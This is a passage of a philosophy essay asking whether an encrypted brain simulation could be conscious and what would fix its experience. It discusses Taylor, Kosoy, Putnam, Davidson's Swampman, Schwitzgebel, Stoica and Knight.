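Taylor thinks the conclusion leaves three options, which depend on whether someone with complete knowledge of reality could efficiently work out the simulated person's beliefs. By "reality" she means everything that exists, which may include more than physics describes.

One option is that the mind exceeds reality, so that even complete knowledge of reality wouldn't let you calculate the mind efficiently. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory because producing the experience seems to need an extra computation, and there is nowhere for that computation to take place.

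Another possibility is that reality can compute more than physics allows. Our universe might be running on something more powerful than a quantum computer, which could break the encryption quickly. Taylor compares this to creatures in the Game of Life, a simulated grid world with simple, fixed rules. If they encrypted their messages with RSA, a widely used scheme, we could decrypt them with a quantum computer, even if nothing in their world could do so efficiently. But she thinks it would be hard to explain why we would find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing if reality could compute more.

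The remaining option is that reality holds more information than physics does. Facts about the simulated person's beliefs might exist alongside facts about particles, even though the facts about particles fix the facts about beliefs. Reducing everything to particles would then lose something, because nobody could efficiently recover the beliefs from the particles. Taylor thinks that one of the last two options is probably true, and that either would mean strict physicalism is false.

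J Bostock, who commented on the post, finds the first option the most intuitive and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents efficient to compute. Another commenter compares the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the light, the air and the observer fixes how the rainbow looks, and nobody concludes that the rainbow is something beyond physics just because calculating its appearance from all those particles might be infeasible.

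Taylor replied that it isn't clear that the rainbow is hard to calculate in the same sense, and that whatever explains the rainbow should also explain encryption. She is right that the rainbow is a poor example of a hard calculation, and factoring is a better one. The number 8,051 has the prime factors 83 and 97. A number with thousands of digits also determines its prime factors. Finding them may be infeasible, but that difficulty doesn't give the factors any existence beyond the number.

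Taylor answers examples like this by saying that a fact that is hard to compute is more puzzling when somebody observes it. The simulated Alice seems to know what the emails say, whereas an outsider with complete physical knowledge couldn't efficiently find out. But Alice doesn't get this knowledge by doing a hard calculation. The sender wrote and encrypted the emails, and the machine holds their contents in that form. When Alice reads one, the machine forms an encrypted record of her having read it. The slow calculation is needed only to turn that record into plain text, which Alice never has to do. So if functionalism is true, her experience consists of the machine's activity, and no further process has to decode that activity for her. Taylor's argument gives little reason to reject physicalism unless experience requires such decoding.

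### States that are determinate but unreadable

An encrypted simulation can have a determinate state that no one can discover in practice. The computer stores the public key, which it uses to keep the noise down. Under that key, a properly encrypted number can't stand for both 0 and 1, because then the secret key wouldn't decrypt it reliably. So the hardware state fixes the encrypted brain state even after every copy of the secret key is gone.

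Some encryption does leave the message undetermined. A one-time pad is a string of random bits, each of which is combined with one bit of the message by exclusive OR. If the scrambled message is 1011, a pad of 0110 gives the message 1101, and a pad of 0011 gives 1000. Without the pad, all 16 four-bit messages fit equally well, so even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the original.

Even trying every wrong key on an encrypted machine would be very unlikely to turn up another mind. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, a wrong key produces what are in effect random bits, and a sensible brain state has to pass 2,000 independent tests, each of which random bits pass half the time. The chance that a particular wrong key's output passes them all is 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so the chance that any wrong key's output does is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The exception is a machine deliberately built to have two readings,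 like the one Wegloop and Vach made.

Homomorphic encryption also matters to scientists who look for patterns in the brain that represent things. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it as an extreme case of a system that computes reliably on representations designed to be unreadable. They also describe a milder case, an ordinary neural network that learned to detect both a simple and a complicated feature of its input, and did so perfectly on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the complicated one for only about 5%. A scientist who looked for the strongest signals could easily miss the complicated feature, even though the network computed it reliably. Likewise, failing to find a toothache in a simulated brain would be weak evidence that there wasn't one.

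Bostock suggested that an observer who could understand an ordinary brain by modelling its causes could do the same for an encrypted one. Modelling the machine's circuits would be easy, but another commenter pointed out that to understand a brain, it helps to see what it senses and does and to notice when it returns to a similar state, all of which encryption hides. An observer could encrypt a copy of herself with the public key and examine the simulated person from inside, as Alice reads the emails, but she couldn't report back.

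### Whether only cheap decodings count

Some answers to Putnam's rock rule out decodings that take too much work. Such a rule allows the encrypted mind if the person decoding it starts with the key, because the key makes each brain state quick to read and is tiny compared with the list of at least 1.8 × 10¹⁴ bits needed to decode the rock. If the rule also requires that someone could quickly find the decoding from the hardware alone, it excludes the encrypted mind.

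Adele Lopez, commenting on Taylor's post, prefers simpler functions from physical to mental states over more contrived ones. One way to apply this is the earlier proposal to weight an interpretation by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its shortest description. For the encrypted simulation, the description can say "try every secret key until one matches the public key in memory." This search would take an absurdly long time, but describing it takes far fewer bits than including a 1,000-bit key, which would reduce the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A preference for short descriptions therefore doesn't exclude the encrypted mind unless running time also counts against an interpretation.

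Vanessa Kosoy proposes a rule that does exclude consciousness in this case. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, presents a theory of how an agent should reason about a physical world that contains it. Part of the theory determines which computations the universe is running. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Kosoy sketches how this part would apply to Gottesman's example. Alice, the simulated person, has an experience only if the universe is running her program on the corresponding input, and it is running the program only if physical history would have been different had the program given a different output. Kosoy judges this by what Alice herself knows about physics and mathematics. Without the secret key, Alice can't predict how a different decision of hers would change the encrypted numbers, so the universe isn't running her program and she has no experiences. Kosoy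 suspects the same is true of people inside black holes.

Her rule gives a clear answer, but it makes experience depend on what Alice could work out about her own hardware. If someone emailed the simulated Alice her secret key, she might begin to have experiences only then, even though she had already been talking about having them. A person with an ordinary brain doesn't need to understand how her neurons encode her thoughts to feel a toothache.

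Any rule that requires the decoding to be quick to find needs a time limit. Suppose a computer tests 10¹² keys per second, and trying them all is the best available attack. A 40-bit key takes about a second to find, an 80-bit key about 38,000 years, and a 128-bit key about 10¹⁹ years. We could then run the same simulation with longer and longer keys, much as Chalmers imagines gradually replacing neurons. The decrypted reports would stay the same, but under the rule, the experience would have to fade or vanish at some point. The rule's defenders could accept a vague boundary, or say that the reports of an encrypted person are no guide to her experience.

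The boundary would also move if someone found a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption, and simulated people whom everyone had considered unconscious would turn out to have been conscious all along. Until then, a company could apparently prevent its simulated workers from suffering just by encrypting them with a long enough key, even though they would still make the same choices and complaints.

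## Which physical facts could fix a conscious state, and whether it must be definite

An encrypted brain simulation can be in a definite state that nobody can read. Many doubts about simulated minds start from the opposite problem, that nothing in a computer makes its data stand for one thing rather than another. Together with the idea that people always have some definite experience, this gives a short argument that joins the question of whether a simulation feels anything to the question of what it feels:

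1. Every experience is definite. If someone has an experience, there is a fact about whether it is the taste of coffee or a toothache.
2. What stored data represent is not definite unless someone interprets them.
3. So what the data represent can't be what fixes an experience.

The argument also assumes that an outside interpreter can't supply the missing fact. Most people would accept this, since whether a simulated brain has a toothache shouldn't depend on how someone else interprets the computer's memory.

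The argument works well against the view that the simulated particle state fixes the experience. The position of every simulated particle depends on the encoding, so if the experience followed these positions, the charges in memory alone would not determine whether the simulated person had a toothache, or even what body they had.

Computational functionalists can accept the conclusion, because a machine may run a computation whether or not its states stand for anything. The argument applies to their view only if the physical facts also leave open which computation the machine runs.

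### Whether a computer runs a program on every input at once

Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, tries to show that the physical facts leave this open. He considers a computer that keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never returns to an earlier reading. Suppose its program doubles numbers. With input 1, the memory goes from "input 1, no answer" to "input 1, answer 2". With input 2, it goes from "input 2, no answer" to "input 2, answer 4". The stored input and the clock keep the two histories distinct at every step, so we can swap the labels of the whole histories, and each labelled state will still lead to the right next one. A run that ends with the answer 2 then counts as one that ends with the answer 4. Stoica proves that this works for any two inputs to such a program, and concludes that the computer runs the program on all its inputs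 at once.

He illustrates this with a problem about sharing coins. Two friends have three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, and they want equal shares. A program puts a plus sign before the value of each coin that goes to one friend and a minus sign before the others, then adds them up. A total of zero means the shares are equal. If one friend gets everything, the total is 60. Stoica gives a rule that turns the result for one division into the result for any other. In this case, it amounts to subtracting twice the value of every coin that changes hands. If the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin change hands, the rule gives

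60 − 2 × 25 − 2 × 5 = 0

This is correct, since each friend now has 30 cents. But the coins' values are built into the rule, and applying it includes doing the sums. Stoica accepts that this is equivalent to undoing the calculation and repeating it for the new division, though he does it in a single step. Most of the computation happens in the decoding, as with the waterfall that supposedly plays chess.

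Chalmers's conditions for running a computation also exclude this reading. The new total depends on both the stored total and the stored signs, so no separate part of memory holds it. Stoica objects that if a computation had to match the machine's parts, no computer could be universal, meaning able to run every program. For example, a machine with two symbols can simulate one with nine. This shows that requiring a one-to-one match between basic parts would be too strict, but a looser requirement may still be right. The two-symbol machine can store each of the nine symbols in its own group of cells, and changing one group then changes the later steps as it should.

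The joining argument is therefore weak against functionalists who set conditions like Chalmers's. It is stronger when applied to machines that run two computations even under those conditions, such as the one that encrypts two videos in one list of numbers.

### Candidates for what fixes an experience

If an experience doesn't depend on what the data represent, it may depend on the hardware alone, or on the hardware together with its history and surroundings. The table compares these possibilities with the simulated particle state.

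| What fixes the experience | Does supervenience hold? | Is the experience determinate? | What happens if only the encoding changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware state at one moment | Yes, locally | Yes, if some rule links states to experiences | Nothing |
| What the hardware does over time, and how it would respond to changes | Yes, locally | Yes, with such a rule, but there may be several experiences at once | Nothing |
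| The hardware with its history and surroundings | Only globally | Only if the history and surroundings favour one encoding | The experience may change while the hardware stays the same |
| The simulated particle state | Not on the hardware alone | Only relative to an encoding | The experience changes |

Here, changing only the encoding means adopting a new rule for interpreting the machine's states without changing the machine. If a programmer rewrites the memory in a new format, the hardware's physical state changes too.

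A single moment is probably too short to fix a conscious state. A neuron that fires ten times a second and one that fires twenty times may be in much the same electrical state between firings, so an experience that depends on the rate of firing needs a longer stretch of activity. If the momentary state includes only the stored charges, a paused computer would have any experience that a running one has. Adding every current and velocity avoids this, because the fuller state and the laws of physics together determine what the machine will do next and how it would respond to interference. But then the momentary state matters mainly because of the activity it leads to.

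Activity over time is the most promising basis for fixing a conscious state, and both functionalists and integrated information theorists can accept it. They disagree about which features of the activity count. Functionalists also disagree about whether unused dispositions count, as Maudlin's machine with idle parts shows. These disputes leave us unsure which experience a machine has, but they don't make its experience depend on an encoding.

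### History and surroundings

Externalism about mental content is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound that looks and tastes like water. When a person on Earth and her double on that planet say "water", each means the liquid around her, so they mean different things even if their brains are identical except for which liquid they contain.

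An externalist can reject the premise that data need an interpreter. Suppose engineers simulate Ann's brain from a scan. Each record in the computer got its starting values from a particular neuron in her brain, which is a good reason to say that the record represents that neuron. That reason still holds if everyone who knows the encoding dies.

It is less plausible that history also fixes what the simulation feels. Putnam's two people mean different things by "water", but there is no obvious reason why their thirst should feel different. A theory of what thoughts refer to therefore can't be extended to feelings without a further argument.

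In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to recognise them. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise them, because he has never met them, and that his words don't mean anything. It is much harder to believe that Swampman feels nothing if he has a decayed tooth and is holding his jaw. Fred Dretske, who thought that experience depends on what a creature's states evolved or learned to represent, accepted that Swampman would feel nothing. Most people would take that implication as a reason to reject the theory.

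Anyone who accepts this view also has to explain when Swampman's experience begins. He starts to acquire a history as soon as he leaves the swamp. If a day of history isn't enough for him to feel a toothache but ten years are, then he begins to feel pain at some point in between, even though he has reported pain all along. His case resembles that of Joe, whose experience supposedly fades as surgeons replace his neurons, except that Swampman's brain may be made entirely of living cells.

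The same test applies to a computer. If the machine that simulates Ann has a toothache but an exact copy that came together by chance doesn't, then experience doesn't supervene locally on the hardware. A machine's history also doesn't always favour one reading. Two teams, each knowing only its own key, might together build the machine that holds two encrypted videos. That machine's history would support both readings equally well.

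### Whether every experience is definite

The premise that every experience is definite is easily confused with two stronger claims. The first is that experiences never have vague contents. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) gives the example of imagining a speckled hen without imagining an exact number of speckles. The image is vague, but the person imagining it is definitely having that experience. The second claim is that there is always a fact about whether a creature has any experience at all. Schwitzgebel denies this and calls the exceptions borderline consciousness.

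He argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, or some cases are borderline. Someone who says that everything is conscious still has to say which combinations of particles are conscious. If all of them are, the number of conscious systems that each particle in your body belongs to has about 10⁷⁹ digits. Someone who says that nothing is conscious will probably still want a word for the difference between feeling a pinch and digesting lunch, and will have to say where that difference begins.

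This leaves either a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious states or borderline cases. Schwitzgebel thinks that most scientific theories favour borderline cases, because they base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. Global workspace theory, for example, doesn't specify exactly how much of the brain must be able to use information before that information becomes conscious. Schwitzgebel also notes that experimenters sometimes measure brain activity between the usual conscious and nonconscious patterns, which counts against the view that consciousness appears suddenly, as ice does when water reaches its freezing point. Engineers could also build intermediate cases. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* points out that an AI system could make information available to only some of its processes.

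Many philosophers find borderline consciousness inconceivable. Schwitzgebel lists Michael Antony, Searle and Chalmers among those who have rejected it, often for this reason. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* illustrates the thought with a dim light, which is still definitely a light. Schwitzgebel replies in the blog post *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) that the objection makes a paradoxical demand. When we try to imagine what a borderline state is like, we imagine a definite experience, which a borderline state isn't. This is a fair answer, though it doesn't give us a clear example of such a state.

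According to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had earlier defended borderline cases of consciousness, though not in detail. The review of his book describes a conflict between the intuition about the light and physicalism. If an experience is a complicated pattern of brain activity, and such patterns have no exact boundaries, it is hard to see how the experience could have an exact boundary. People who insist that it does therefore have a reason to doubt that experiences are such patterns.

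Even if borderline consciousness exists, it doesn't show that a machine could have an experience with no fact about whether it was the taste of coffee or a toothache. Borderline cases normally lie between neighbours on a scale, as turquoise lies between blue and green. There may be no fact about whether someone falling asleep still feels a toothache, but this gives us no reason to think that she might equally well be tasting coffee.

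Borderline consciousness does weaken one argument for the premise, though. If we can't trust our inability to imagine a borderline state, we shouldn't trust our inability to imagine a state undecided between coffee and toothache either. Our own experiences also give us evidence only about brains. A better argument is that nothing can have an experience without having some particular kind of experience, just as nothing can have a shape without having some particular shape, even if its edges are blurred. This makes the premise plausible in the limited form the joining argument needs, but the comparison with shapes is only an analogy.

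### Four responses to rival readings

Suppose that a machine satisfies the conditions for running a brain simulation under two readings. Under one, the simulated person is tasting coffee, and under the other, she has a toothache. There are four possible responses:

| Response | What it implies about the machine |
|---|---|
| Neither | It has neither experience, because computation isn't what produces experience. |
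| Both | It has two experiences, one for each reading. |
| A psychophysical law | A law of nature that links physical states to experiences selects one reading. |
| No fact | Nothing settles which experience it has. |

Stoica favours the first response. He thinks that if computation produced minds, each brain would have a mind for every reading, and nearly all of these minds would be incoherent. Suppose a worldview consists of 100 yes-or-no beliefs and only one combination is fully coherent. Then 100 combinations differ from it by one belief, 4,950 differ by two, and the numbers keep growing up to 50 differences. If all these minds existed, yours would be extremely unlikely to be coherent. Since it is coherent, Stoica concludes that your mind isn't a computation.

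If we should expect to be typical minds, this is a good reason not to accept every reading. Greg Egan doubts the dust theory for a similar reason, that minds in chaotic surroundings would vastly outnumber the rest. But a functionalist who accepts only readings that match the machine's separate parts doesn't have to posit vast numbers of incoherent minds. If a machine really contains two simulations, the natural response is then that it has both experiences. This keeps the premise that every experience is definite, because each of the two is definite.

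How many minds a system contains may be less definite than which experiences occur in it. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a mind, modelled on one in a science fiction novel, that is not clearly either one subject spread over many places or a group of subjects in communication. A machine running two simulations that exchanged some of their data might be a similar case, though there could still be a fact about which experiences occurred in it.

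A law of nature could also fix which experience a physical state produces. Chalmers already treats his principle of organisational invariance as such a law, and someone could add that only the reading with the shortest description produces an experience. This would keep supervenience and give a single answer. But the law might have to choose between two encryption keys of the same length, and any rule for breaking the tie would seem arbitrary. The law would also be hard to test, because the simulated person under the rejected key would go through the same computation as she would in a machine of her own, and would report the same toothache.

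Someone who says there is no fact about which experience the machine has must give up the premise that every experience is definite. They can still keep supervenience by counting "undecided between coffee and toothache" as a possible mental state, which every machine in the same physical state would share. So supervenience alone doesn't guarantee a determinate experience. But it is unclear what this undecided state could be, and whether anyone would have a reason to relieve the pain in it. We seldom need to accept such a state, because if the readings depend on different features of the hardware, the machine can have both experiences, and if they only relabel the same features, a functionalist can say that they describe the same experience.

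### Stoica's argument that structure is not enough

Stoica also has a more general argument, which applies to brains as well as computers. *Are observers reducible to structures?* (Stoica, 2023) asks whether an observer could consist only of structure, meaning relations between things and how those relations change. If so, any system with the same structure as your brain would be as conscious as you are, whatever the intrinsic nature of its parts.

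In quantum theory, a vector |ψ⟩ represents the state of the world, and mathematical operators represent physical properties such as position. One operator, the Hamiltonian H, represents energy and determines how the state changes. Let S be a transformation that leaves H the same, so that

SHS† = H

where S† reverses S. Now replace each position operator x with x′ = SxS†, and treat every other property the same way. The new operators have the same relations to one another and to H as the old ones had. So nothing in those relations tells us that x is position and x′ isn't. But the world may look very different when we describe the same vector |ψ⟩ with the new operators, much as the same byte gives a different number under a new encoding.

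Suppose that you remember a red apple on the kitchen table. Stoica argues that some of these transformations give a description that contains a structure exactly like you, with the same memory, but in which the apple is green, or there is no apple. He then argues that the alternative surroundings are evenly distributed. The probability that the memory is right is

μ(match) / [μ(match) + μ(mismatch)]

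where μ measures how many of the alternatives match the memory or don't. With an even distribution, this is no better than a guess. If there were 100 equally common colours, the memory would be right in one case out of 100. So if every structure like you were an observer, observers would know nothing about the outside world. Since we do know things about it, Stoica concludes that most of these structures aren't observers, and that real observers have something besides structure. In Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, he identifies this with the intrinsic nature of the things that stand in the relations.

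He considers the objection that evolution would eliminate creatures with false memories. He replies that at any later moment, other descriptions will contain structures just like the survivors, again with false memories. He gives a similar answer to appeals to the special, orderly state in which the universe began, which he says looks orderly only under some of the descriptions.

The claim about an even distribution is questionable. A transformation that leaves H the same also leaves the probability of each energy the same, so it can't turn the state of the world into just any other state. Stoica needs to show that the surroundings such transformations can reach are varied and evenly distributed enough to make memory worthless. He also assumes that we should reason as if we were picked at random from all these structures.

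If the argument succeeds, it shows that something besides relations makes position different from its mathematical substitutes. That something could be a basic fact about physical space, unrelated to experience. Stoica replies that the structures in the other descriptions would take their own substitutes for position to be real position. But someone who believes in a real physical space can deny that those structures are observers, because their parts aren't located in it.

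A computational functionalist can say the same. Computational functionalism is a claim about physical machines, and Chalmers requires their parts to occupy distinct physical regions. Stoica's argument is therefore a bigger problem for people who think physics consists only of relations. It doesn't show that a simulation would feel nothing, because a computer's chips are in the same space as our brains and are made of the same kinds of particles.

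### Knight's argument against copying conscious states

If an experience depends on a limited region of hardware, it should be possible in principle to have the same experience twice, by making a second copy of that region. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that this conflicts with the idea that a person continues over time. He shows that three assumptions can't all be true:

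1. Supervenience: some physical state, much smaller than the whole universe, is enough to produce a particular person's conscious state.
2. Identity: if that physical state develops into another that produces consciousness, the same person has the later experience.
3. Copiability: the physical state can occur again elsewhere, without preventing other copies from developing.

Suppose a scientist records Alice's state, destroys the original and makes two copies in distant places. By the first two assumptions, each copy is Alice and goes on being Alice. The copies then open their eyes and see different things. Knight asks whether Alice experiences neither view, both, or only one. It can't be neither, because each copy would have continued as Alice if the other hadn't existed, and they are too far apart to affect each other. He says it can't be both either, because at that distance what one copy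 experiences can't depend on what is happening to the other.

According to special relativity, observers can disagree about which copy wakes up first, which is a problem for the view that only the first copy to wake is Alice. Suppose one copy wakes on Earth and the other wakes on Mars a minute later by Earth's clocks, when Mars is three light-minutes away. For someone travelling from Earth towards Mars at more than a third of the speed of light, the copy on Mars wakes first.

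Knight (2020) had claimed that no physical process could duplicate a conscious state or reset it to an earlier one. He later concluded only that nobody can copy conscious states if they belong to a person who continues over time. Since anyone can copy software, he infers that a program either isn't conscious or has no lasting identity.

The argument's main weakness is how Knight excludes the answer "both". After the copying, there could be two people, each remembering being Alice and seeing one of the views. Nobody would see both, so no signal would have to pass between them. Knight's second assumption rules this out by making both copies the same person as the original, and so the same person as each other. That leads to a contradiction as soon as they see different things, even if they are in the same room. Knight himself says the argument doesn't strictly need relativity.

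He defends the assumption by arguing that science depends on it, because a scientist who plans an experiment must expect to be the same person who reads the result. But the scientist needs only reliable memories and records, and both copies of a scientist would have those. He also points out that we plan for the future as if we will be there to experience it. Someone who could pay $10,000 for a week in Tahiti, or $6,000 to send an exact copy instead, would want to know which trip she would experience. This shows how strongly we believe in continuing identity, but we formed that belief in a world where nobody has been copied.

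Knight makes a similar argument about copies at different times, which would apply to a simulation that someone resets and runs again. He says Alice's experience must be simultaneous in both runs because it includes the same feeling of "now". The first run would then depend on whether a second ever happened. But yesterday's toothache and today's can both feel as if they are happening now without happening at the same time.

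Knight's argument is about who has an experience, not which experience it is. He allows that two people could have experiences that feel the same, and that a program might be conscious without a lasting identity. Two copies of Ann's simulation could therefore each have a definite toothache, even if there were no fact about which was Ann.
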